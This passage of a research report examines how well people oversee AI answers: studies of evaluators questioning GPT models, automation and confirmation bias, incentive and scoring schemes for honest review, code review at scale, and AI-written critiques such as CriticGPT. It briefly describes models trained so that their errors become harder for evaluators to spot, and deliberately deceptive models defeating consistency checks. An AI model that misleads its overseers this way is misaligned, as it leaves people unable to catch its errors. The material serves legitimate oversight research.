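The real figure was 75.4%. The match is this close partly by luck, because the calculation assumes that the model does as well on questions the person can't answer as on those they can. If the same questions are hard for both, copying the model's answers would raise scores less. The message counts are also inconclusive, because people probably ask more about hard questions and get more of them wrong, however useful their questioning is. So the reanalysis shows that the MMLU result could occur without critical evaluation, though some may have taken place.

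Participants couldn't have known the answers to the story questions beforehand, because they hadn't read the stories, and the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy. They could check the model's claims against the text on the screen. This makes the story questions better evidence than the other half of the experiment that people can oversee a model, but it also made the oversight easier.

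As models improve, people gain less by answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest. Under the same assumptions, the gain over the model alone is the share of answers the person knows multiplied by the model's error rate. That is 18 points for the model above, 4 points for a model that is right 90% of the time, and less than 1 point for one that is right 98% of the time. Even that last figure is too high, because a model that accurate will rarely be wrong about things an ordinary person knows.

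### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues chose questions for their own experiments that participants were unlikely to be able to answer. The conversations about law, medicine and Lojban discussed earlier come from Study 1, described in the extended version of their paper. Each of its 192 participants answered four two-choice questions. Participants were right 55% of the time without help, barely better than guessing. They could then question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time. The instructions recommended the tactics that Bowman's participants had found useful.

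After these conversations, participants were right 71% of the time, significantly less often than the model, which was right 75% of the time. They had some ability to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The odds they gave its direct answer rose about 4.5-fold on average when it was right, but still rose 2.2-fold when it was wrong.

The published figures also allow a rough test of deference. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) ended up with the right answer. To reach 71% accuracy overall, participants must have given the wrong answer on about 18% of the questions that the model had got right. They were therefore about twice as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, but they needed to be three times as likely to match the model's accuracy.

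The 37.5% figure overstates how well people caught the model's errors. It includes the 20 cases already described, in which the model itself argued for the right answer, and a few in which people had clicked the wrong option by mistake or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40 cases, about a fifth of all the model's errors, someone drew contradictory statements out of the model, worked out the answer from its replies, or both.

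Half the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Psychologists have long known that considering the opposite view can reduce bias, and these participants did move less towards the model's answer than the others. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference was not significant. They were significantly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. There was no matching drop in accuracy on the questions the model had got right.

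The arguments worsened the Brier score from 0.329 to 0.376. The other group's confident deference to the model helped its score only because the model was usually right. If the model had been wrong on most questions, the same confidence would have produced very poor scores.

Study 1 also tested a financial incentive. All participants could earn a £6 bonus, but the researchers told only half of them about it. Participants earned the bonus if having another AI imitate their way of questioning the model raised the AI's accuracy by at least ten percentage points on 72 similar questions. Knowing about the bonus had no detectable effect on people's accuracy or their confidence in the model's answers.

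This is weak evidence about incentives in general, because participants would learn the result only a month or two later, had no way to practise, and could earn nothing even if they answered all their own questions correctly. Nobody earned the reward, though one participant came close, with conversations that raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues suspect that these unusually long conversations simply gave the model more steps in which to correct itself.

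### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Participants in Study 1 spent a median of seven minutes on each question and could consult only the model they were judging. In Study 2, the main experiment in the published paper, participants had more time and could use the internet. This time they judged an answer that the AI had prepared without them.

The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 per question. The topics were contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, participants:

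1. stated how likely each of the two answers was;
2. read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their probabilities;
3. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools;
4. gave their final probabilities.

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and again participants knew only that it was right most of the time. About half of them also saw six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. One item asked which of two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The translations differed only in using the word *klaku* or *krixa*, and the top suggestions were to look up both words.

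| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw GPT-4's answers, then researched | 74% | 4 |
| Also saw its suggested questions | 73% | 6 |
| Researched without seeing any AI answers (10 people) | 73% | 12 |
| Copying GPT-4 every time | 75% | 0 |

After about 16 hours of research each, participants had done no better than if they had copied GPT-4's answers. The scores of people who had seen those answers clustered around GPT-4's own score, which suggests they mostly followed it. Scores varied much more among the ten people who hadn't seen the answers, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. The group of ten was too small to establish that GPT-4's answers held good researchers back, and its members were recruited separately rather than assigned at random.

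The suggested questions didn't help, probably because many were poor. Specialists thought that only 39% of the questions suggested for the twelve wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth, rising to 55% among those GPT-4 had labelled high priority.

The first 67 participants did slightly worse with the suggestions (72% against 74%). The researchers paid the other 39 an extra $15 for each correct answer and let them research for longer or stop once they had nothing left to look up. The suggestions made no significant difference for this second group. Because the pay and the instructions changed together, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pay.

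More worryingly, participants became surer of GPT-4's answer during their research, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Without the suggestions, the odds they assigned to the correct answer roughly doubled between steps 2 and 4. This doesn't necessarily mean they got better at spotting errors, because GPT-4 was right three times in four, so anyone who became surer of everything it wrote would also have become surer of the correct answer on average.

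Participants' notes show how this happened. One concluded that GPT-4 must be right because they had found nothing "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Others checked its claims one at a time and became more confident with each one they confirmed. This is risky because a wrong legal answer can contain five true statements and one bad inference, and confirming the statements tells you very little about whether the inference is sound.

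People can reasonably become surer of an answer after looking for evidence against it and finding none. For example, say someone is 75% sure of the AI's answer, and a search would find contrary evidence half the time if the answer is wrong and one time in ten if it is right. By Bayes' rule, finding nothing should raise their confidence to 84%, and finding something should lower it to 37.5%. Even a perfect reasoner will therefore become surer of some wrong answers. But when the AI is wrong, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the reasoner's average confidence falls from 75% to about 61%. The size of the fall depends on the numbers chosen, but average confidence in wrong answers never rises if people weigh the evidence correctly, whereas in Study 2 it did rise.

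The study included only twelve wrong answers, and for some of them the evidence online may have been misleading or too technical to find in 20 minutes. Recchia and colleagues also warn that experts might show less bias, and that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods.

### Confirmation bias or automation bias?

*Automation bias* is assuming that a machine's answer is right and neglecting evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is favouring evidence that supports what one already believes, wherever the belief came from. Automation bias can lead an evaluator to believe the AI's answer, and confirmation bias can then keep them believing it while they check.

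In Study 2, automation bias would show up mainly when people read GPT-4's answer, and confirmation bias mainly when they researched the question afterwards. Some of the initial trust was justified, since the researchers had told participants that the AI was usually right. Moving to 75% confidence in its answer, for example, would be a reasonable response to that information. The later rise in confidence in wrong answers is harder to justify, and Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias.

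The study's design can't fully separate confirmation bias from automation bias, because every belief that participants went on to confirm had come from a machine. One participant, who hadn't understood the legal issue well enough to decide, followed the AI because it is right more often than not. That is closer to deference than to a biased reading of evidence. A cleaner test would give two groups the same answer and reasoning, telling one that an AI wrote it and the other that a person did, and ask a third group to research their own first guess. If all three groups searched in the same one-sided way, the cause would be confirmation bias, but if only the group told about the AI did, it would be automation bias.

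Automation bias and confirmation bias need different remedies. Telling people how often an AI is wrong might reduce automation bias, but it does little to stop them from looking only for evidence that supports the AI's answer. Having people research the question before they see that answer may help more with confirmation bias, but it won't work if they can guess the answer. Recchia and colleagues call this an *implicit consultancy effect*. For instance, someone who has to decide whether a powerful model's statements about its own goals are truthful may guess that it will describe itself as safe, and may already be inclined to believe this because the model is usually right about other things.

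Checking is even harder for people who have spent an hour developing an answer with an AI, because they can no longer research the question before seeing the AI's contribution. No experiment here compared them with outsiders, but if confirmation bias is the main reason people miss errors, helping to produce an answer should make that bias worse, since people then start checking with a belief they have already argued for.

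### When people and AI beat the better partner

Recchia's participants did slightly worse than the AI alone, and that is a common result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared human-AI teams with people alone and with the *better partner*, meaning whichever of the person and the AI scored higher alone. The measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. A positive value means that the team did better:

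| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 |
| – on decision tasks | −0.27 |
| – on creation tasks | +0.19 (not significant) |
| – where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| – where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI help than without it, but the better of the two, person or AI, would usually have done better still alone. The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was more capable. One set of experiments in the analysis used AI systems that were right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was worse than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help, which was better than either alone.

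Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the difference must come from the people or the tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, human review helps most when people could have done the task themselves and least when the AI is better than they are, which is where scalable oversight has to work.

In *decision tasks*, people choose from a fixed set of options, as in Recchia's experiments. In *creation tasks*, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant. The positive figure for creation tasks is encouraging because these tasks are closer to what people make with AI at work, but it is based on only 34 of the 370 results and might be due to chance.

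Vaccaro and colleagues think teams do better on creation tasks because the work divides more naturally, since a person can supply the idea and leave routine passages to the AI. In most decision tasks, the AI makes the whole decision and the person then makes it again. But these experiments measured the quality of the result, which doesn't show whether the person can judge it. Someone could write a better report with an AI than without one and still not know which of its paragraphs is wrong.

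Most of the AI systems in that analysis were older than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated it in *AutoAnalysis*, using 420 papers on generative AI. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. When they left out the experiments with the most unusual results, the shortfall shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant.

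In this newer set, AI did much better than people on decision tasks and about as well as them on creation tasks, so the earlier difference between the two kinds of task may partly reflect who was more capable. Teams also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. However, researchers mostly had not compared divided and undivided versions of the same work, so something else about those experiments may explain the result.

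### Why difficulty counts twice

Answers to harder questions are harder to check. A person who can't follow a legal argument can't find the flaw in it, and may not know what to look up. Checking can also be difficult when the checker could do the task. Recchia and colleagues cite a study by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to find an input that would make a subtly wrong program fail, even for problems they could solve from scratch.

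Difficulty also changes which errors are left to find. When a model improves, the first errors to disappear are likely to be those that people would have noticed. The table follows one evaluator, whose skill never changes, as they check 1,000 answers by an older model and 1,000 by a better one. The numbers are invented:

| Kind of error | Share the evaluator catches | Older model: errors made (caught) | Better model: errors made (caught) |
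|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 80% | 100 (80) | 5 (4) |
| Moderate | 40% | 100 (40) | 30 (12) |
| Subtle | 10% | 50 (5) | 40 (4) |
| All | – | 250 (125) | 75 (20) |

The evaluator catches half of the older model's errors but only 27% of the better model's. They can also raise fewer false alarms with the better model, because the deference test requires them to be about 12 times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, up from 3 times with the older model.

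The better model is still an improvement, since 55 errors get past the evaluator instead of 125. But people tend to give better models harder work. If that brings the number of errors back up to 250, and the better model's mix of errors stays the same, about 183 will get through, more than with the older model. This assumes that the evaluator is as good at spotting each kind of error in the harder work as in the easier work, which is unlikely.

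Some evidence supports the table's assumption that better models make errors that are harder to spot, but no study has tested it directly. In Study 1, people caught GPT-3.5's errors largely by getting it to contradict itself, and Recchia and colleagues expect this to fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive. They also cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which judges agreed more with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result. However, those advisers had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the experiment measured how persuasive they were, not how visible their honest mistakes would be. The RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues showed that training can make a model's errors harder to spot, but that training hardly improved the model's accuracy.

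A direct test would give the same people answers from models of increasing ability, on questions of increasing difficulty, and record the share of errors they catch at each step. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any new oversight method with *open consultancy*, in which the AI picks the answer it prefers and argues for it. Study 2 used this set-up, which resembles asking a chatbot a question. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy by a frontier model.

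## What gives a contributor reason to criticise honestly?

A fault can survive review because the evaluator doesn't look for it, looks but misses it, or notices it and keeps quiet. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers were looking for faults and had no reason to hide them, so their problem was mostly that they missed them. Rewards can make people look harder and report more of what they find, but they can't do much to help people recognise faults, because paying people more doesn't teach them a subject such as contract law.

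Contributors have more reason than outsiders to keep quiet about a fault, since it is partly theirs. However, nearly all the experiments in this section had people judge a machine's answers rather than work they had helped to make, so the conclusions about contributors are based on calculation and analogy.

### When is a doubt worth reporting?

Suppose a reviewer earns 4 points for each fault that someone later confirms and loses 1 for each false alarm. If they think a passage is faulty with probability p, reporting it earns them 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 points on average. This is positive whenever p is above 0.2, so they can expect to gain points by reporting many passages that are probably fine.

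Now suppose the reviewer helped to write the text, and that they lose 2 points in reputation for admitting a possible fault, whether or not anyone confirms it. Reporting now earns 5p − 3, and the threshold rises to 0.6. A contributor with the same doubts as an outsider will therefore keep quiet about passages they consider between 20% and 60% likely to be faulty, which the outsider would report. If their reputation suffers only when the fault turns out to be real, the threshold falls to one third.

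An organisation could bring the threshold back down to 0.2 by awarding 14 points for each confirmed fault, but contributors could then gain points by adding faults and reporting them. Penalising silence is safer. If an independent check catches half of all unreported faults, and the contributor loses 20 points for each one caught, staying silent loses them 10p points on average. Reporting is then the better choice whenever 5p − 3 > −10p, which is again when p is above 0.2.

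### Paying people to look

Looking takes effort, and people may reasonably decide that it isn't worth it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe a person who earns γ for a right final answer, loses β for a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ if they work out the answer themselves. This person does best by accepting the AI's answer whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β),

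where P_AI and P_H are the AI's and the person's chances of being right. If γ and β are both 5 and λ is 1, someone who would be right 80% of the time should accept answers from an AI that is right only 70% of the time. They know they are better than the AI, but the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort.

A bonus for right answers that people work out themselves can correct this. Holstein and colleagues tested two versions of the bonus with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs. One group earned £0.06 per right answer. A second earned £0.03 per right answer, plus £0.03 if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned £0.03 per right answer, plus £0.06 if they had solved the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low. The most anyone could earn was £1.80 in each group.

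The selective bonus reduced over-reliance and improved results. The bonus on every image led people to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy, which makes sense because it also paid them to ignore the AI where the AI was better. But the selective bonus works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its errors, and a tool can insert a false reference without showing low confidence.

Money at stake also made people more cautious in experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, with 843 people, some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each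 wrong one:

| Condition | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

With money at stake, participants asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3. They got more answers right, but still declined to answer far less often than people who had no AI.

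Under these payments, people should answer whenever they are more than 50% sure. In a similar experiment that also recorded confidence, participants who had access to the AI and money at stake were 73.5% confident on average, so answering was sensible given what they believed, but only 17% of their answers were right. The payments gave them a reason to be careful but didn't show them that the AI was wrong. It is also unusual for an AI to be nearly always wrong, and with a better one the same willingness to answer would often earn them money.

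Other bonuses have had less effect. The £6 bonus for questioning a chatbot well had no detectable effect. Jain and colleagues found that paying raters for correct verdicts didn't raise their overall accuracy, though it seemed to help on the harder sentences that the AI fact-checker had got wrong.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many experiments find automation bias because participants have no reason to check properly. Four of the studies it covers found no automation bias, and all four had experts doing tasks from their own field. Experts have more at stake, but they also know more, so this comparison can't show whether people with automation bias fail to check the AI's output or check it and miss the errors.

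### Scoring honest probabilities

Reviewers who can say only "fault" or "no fault" have to hide how sure they are. An organisation could instead ask for a probability and apply the squared-gap penalty from the Brier score. Someone who believes a fault is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if they say so. If they say 95% to sound decisive, they expect 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² ≈ 0.27. In general, a person who believes p and says q expects a penalty of

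p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only (q − p)² depends on what they say, and it is smallest when they say what they believe. A rule under which honesty gives the best expected score is called a *proper scoring rule*. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the plain gap between the probability and the outcome, someone who believes the probability is 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so they would do best by exaggerating.

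The Brier penalty also gives contributors a reason to check for faults. Someone who has no idea whether there is a fault expects a penalty of 0.25. If an hour of checking would leave them 90% sure either way, their expected penalty would fall to 0.09, so checking is worthwhile if they value that reduction more than the hour.

Concern for reputation can still distort a contributor's answer. Suppose reporting a probability of q adds a reputational penalty of 0.4q to the Brier penalty. Their best answer is then 20 points below their belief, so they say 50% when they believe 70%. Making the Brier penalty ten times as large shrinks this gap to two points.

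Someone must eventually check whether the fault was real, but they don't need to do this for every passage. Checking a random tenth and multiplying the penalties by ten gives people the same incentive on average, as long as the choice of passages doesn't depend on what people said.

### When nobody can check the answer

Some questions, such as whether an argument is convincing, may never have a ground truth to score against. *Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced, pays people for reports that help predict other people's reports. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) illustrates it with academic peer review. The editor can't observe how good a paper is, but a bad paper should get more negative reports.

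Suppose half of all drafts are flawed, and each reviewer gets a bad impression of 80% of the flawed drafts and 20% of the sound ones. The probability that a second reviewer has a bad impression is then 0.68 if the first reviewer has one, and 0.32 if the first has a good impression. The organiser treats the first reviewer's report as a prediction of the second's, using 0.68 for a bad report and 0.32 for a good one, and applies the Brier penalty once the second report is in. If the second reviewer is honest, a first reviewer with a bad impression expects a penalty of 0.22 for reporting it and 0.35 for hiding it.

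Simply paying reviewers to agree would not encourage honest criticism when faults are rare. If only 5% of drafts are flawed, a reviewer with a bad impression should still expect the other reviewer to have a good one about 70% of the time, and would do best to withhold the criticism.

Peer prediction assumes that all reviewers start with the same beliefs about how common flaws are and how often people notice them. The original form also requires the organiser to know these beliefs. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) also points out that dishonest strategies often earn higher rewards than honesty. In the example, two reviewers who call every draft flawed without reading it are each penalised only 0.10.

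Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* asks each person to give an answer and predict how others will answer. Answers that are more common than predicted score higher, and the organiser doesn't need to know people's starting beliefs. If 30% of reviewers report a flaw when the typical prediction was 15%, those who reported it score ln(0.30/0.15) ≈ 0.69, and those who didn't score ln(0.70/0.85) ≈ −0.19. A separate score rewards good predictions. The method relies on people treating their own impression as evidence of what others saw. Someone who notices a flaw expects more people to have noticed it than the rest of the group will predict, so they expect to score higher by reporting it.

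*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) notes that the original proof that honesty is the best response assumes an infinite number of respondents, but a draft may have only two or three reviewers. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) criticises both methods for assuming that people who observe the same thing end up with the same beliefs, and proposes a method that assumes shared starting beliefs instead. A co-author and an outsider are unlikely to meet either condition. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that people don't always tell the truth under peer prediction, even in the laboratory.

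Honest reviewers can also make the same mistake. A payment based on agreement would have rewarded Topaz's peer reviewers for all missing the false reference. Reviewers who all ask the same AI to assess a draft would regularly be rewarded for shared mistakes, even if they didn't know about one another.

### Having to answer for a verdict

Organisations more often rely on *accountability*, meaning that people expect to have to justify their judgement to someone. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of experiments found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks, according to Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*.

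In *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989), Tetlock and colleagues proposed that people who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards that view, while people who don't know try to anticipate objections. They also proposed that people already committed to a position mostly defend it. An article in Government Executive (2017) calls this defence *post-decisional bolstering* and says it makes people more extreme and rigid.

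A contributor who has to justify a finished report is in the worst position to criticise it, particularly if they know their manager is keen on AI. They are more likely to be self-critical if they know from the start that they will have to answer questions from someone whose views they can't guess, and if they can still change the text.

The experiments on automation bias mostly used simulated flying. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a study of 80 students, half of whom had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. On average, those with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the researchers had told them that the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right. They still handled more of the 100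 events correctly than the unaided students (88.7 against 83.7), because the aid was usually right.

Wilkins reports that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later found that accountability reduced both kinds of error. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Accountability removed the extra errors that came with the less accurate aid.

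In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots and found that making them accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because the pilots already felt as accountable as an experiment could make them. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more, but careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managerial decisions, accountability made people more confident in their predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate.

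### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists for the same purpose. Buçinca and colleagues found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. However, people preferred the designs that helped them less, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

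Later work is less encouraging. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports an experiment where people who decided first were 65% more likely to revise their answers than people who saw the AI's answer first, but were no more accurate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment on predicting risk and concluded that deciding first can bring people's overall reliance on the AI closer to the right level, without necessarily helping them recognise when its judgement is better than theirs. On the deference test, this means people may reverse a more sensible number of answers but still reverse the wrong ones.

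A first judgement can also be hard to give up. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 206 cases, from 27 people, where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. After allowing for whether the person and the AI were right, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, so confident people resisted good advice as well as bad.

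Before they prompt, co-authors can decide what the AI's output must contain by listing the claims that will need a source or writing a program's tests. None of these experiments tested this approach, but it would at least give co-authors a standard that the AI's draft hadn't influenced.

### Giving the review to someone else

An outside reviewer doesn't suffer the contributor's loss of reputation, so their threshold in the earlier example is 0.2 rather than 0.6. They also have no position to defend. But they know less about what the author intended, and reviewing takes time from their own work.

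He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happened to outside review at a software company as AI increased output. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it. The researchers analysed 196,212 of them by 802 developers:

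| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers did as much detailed reviewing as ever, but it covered a smaller share of the work. If the share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% during that growth, their number rose about ninefold.

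This doesn't prove that more faults got through. A reviewer who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong may also approve it without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But they warn that their measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. After allowing for size, author and month, pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. Reviewers may have been more careful with them, or the changes may have been harder to understand.

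The company's target also gave reviewers little reason to criticise. It counted merged changes, so reviewing a colleague's code added nothing to the reviewer's own total. He et al. didn't test whether this affected reviews, and lack of time alone could explain the results. They recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes can be merged without a human reviewer.

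Using AI doesn't have to lead to less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, where someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared in results weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for most of it.

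Outside reviewers are also less independent than they used to be. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed had used AI to understand changes or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% had let it write review comments autonomously. Handing the work to another person removes the contributor's reason to keep quiet, but both people may miss a fault if their AIs tend to make the same mistakes.

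## Do AI-written critiques and evidence help people find faults?

A *critique* is a statement of what is wrong with an output, such as an AI's report of bugs in a developer's code. People can check a critique, unlike a score. For example, someone who would never have thought to try a program on an empty file can easily do so after reading that it will crash on one. AI critiques could therefore help even people who know less than the AI, as long as checking an alleged fault is easier than finding it. They could also do harm by persuading people that sound work is faulty.

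In most of the experiments below, people judged work by an AI or a stranger rather than work they had helped to make. But an AI critique that a person has edited is a joint output, and some of the results show how well people edit these critiques.

### Finding more flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries of stories and articles by imitating critiques written by people. For example, if a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, a good critique might point out that the kingdom is in a video game.

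Paid evaluators then listed as many faults as they could find in each summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques written by the model, which they could adopt with a click, edit or ignore. Those who saw critiques listed about 50% more faults and took only a little longer. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, while unaided evaluators criticised 54%, and they gave them lower ratings (4.9 out of 7 against 5.6). Most of the extra faults were minor, and many were omissions.

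Evaluators edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, so they may have been accepting false ones. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and describe the flaw. These authors later checked what the evaluators had found:

| Critiques of each misleading summary | Unaided | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
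| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Average number of valid critiques | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Average number of invalid critiques (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The AI's help led people to find more real faults without making their average critique much less accurate. But they also made about 70% more invalid criticisms. All of these summaries contained a flaw, so the test can't measure how often evaluators with AI help would condemn a sound one, the false-alarm rate that the deference test requires. The people who wrote the summaries also decided which criticisms were valid, and they may have been slow to accept criticism of the parts they had meant to get right.

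### Faults a model can recognise but not state

An AI critic can help only with faults it can describe. Saunders and colleagues therefore distinguish a model's abilities to produce an answer, to recognise whether an answer is flawed, and to explain the flaw in a way a person can understand. They call the differences between these abilities *generator-discriminator-critique gaps*.

Suppose a model writes 100 summaries and 40 of them are flawed. When asked whether each summary is flawed, it correctly flags 30 of the 40, but its written critiques identify a real flaw in only 20. The model could improve its work by writing several drafts and discarding those it flags. But for ten of the flawed summaries, it gives evaluators a correct warning without a correct reason. They can't check such a warning, so they have to either trust it or ignore it, which brings back the problem of deference.

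Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap between recognising and stating flaws closes as models get larger. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in critiques. This may be because the models learned by copying people's critiques, and so mention the kinds of fault that people notice. If so, rewarding critiques for being correct and useful might work better than imitation.

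### Catching bugs and inventing them

OpenAI tried this two years later with computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Evaluators who compare two critiques of a program may not know whether it has a bug, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered program, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that would get high ratings.

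The critiques that contractors rated included their own bug descriptions, which they typically rated higher than independent raters did. This is direct evidence that people are lenient towards their own work, although the contractors wrote the descriptions without AI and the paper doesn't report how large the difference was. In the final evaluation, nobody rated their own critique.

In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are in the folder "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's location began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder such as "/safedir2" would also pass. The task came from the study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code.

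Contractors with a median of five years' Python programming experience reviewed the same kind of code, taking about 50 minutes per program. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

Raters preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time for bugs ChatGPT had made itself. A person had already spotted the bugs in the second set, which probably favoured the human critics. Neither set shows how the critics compare on the errors people normally miss in ChatGPT's code.

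The researchers also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. The teams' critiques were much more thorough than those people wrote alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those people wrote alone. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so their main contribution seems to have been removing bad criticisms.

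### How long should a critique be?

A longer list of faults is more likely to include the real one, and also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + bonus × number of comments.

If a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five scores 0.6, a bonus of 0.1 per comment puts the shorter critique ahead, 1.2 to 1.1. A bonus of 0.2 puts the longer one ahead, 1.6 to 1.4. Raising the bonus therefore favors longer critiques, which makes CriticGPT catch more real bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist.

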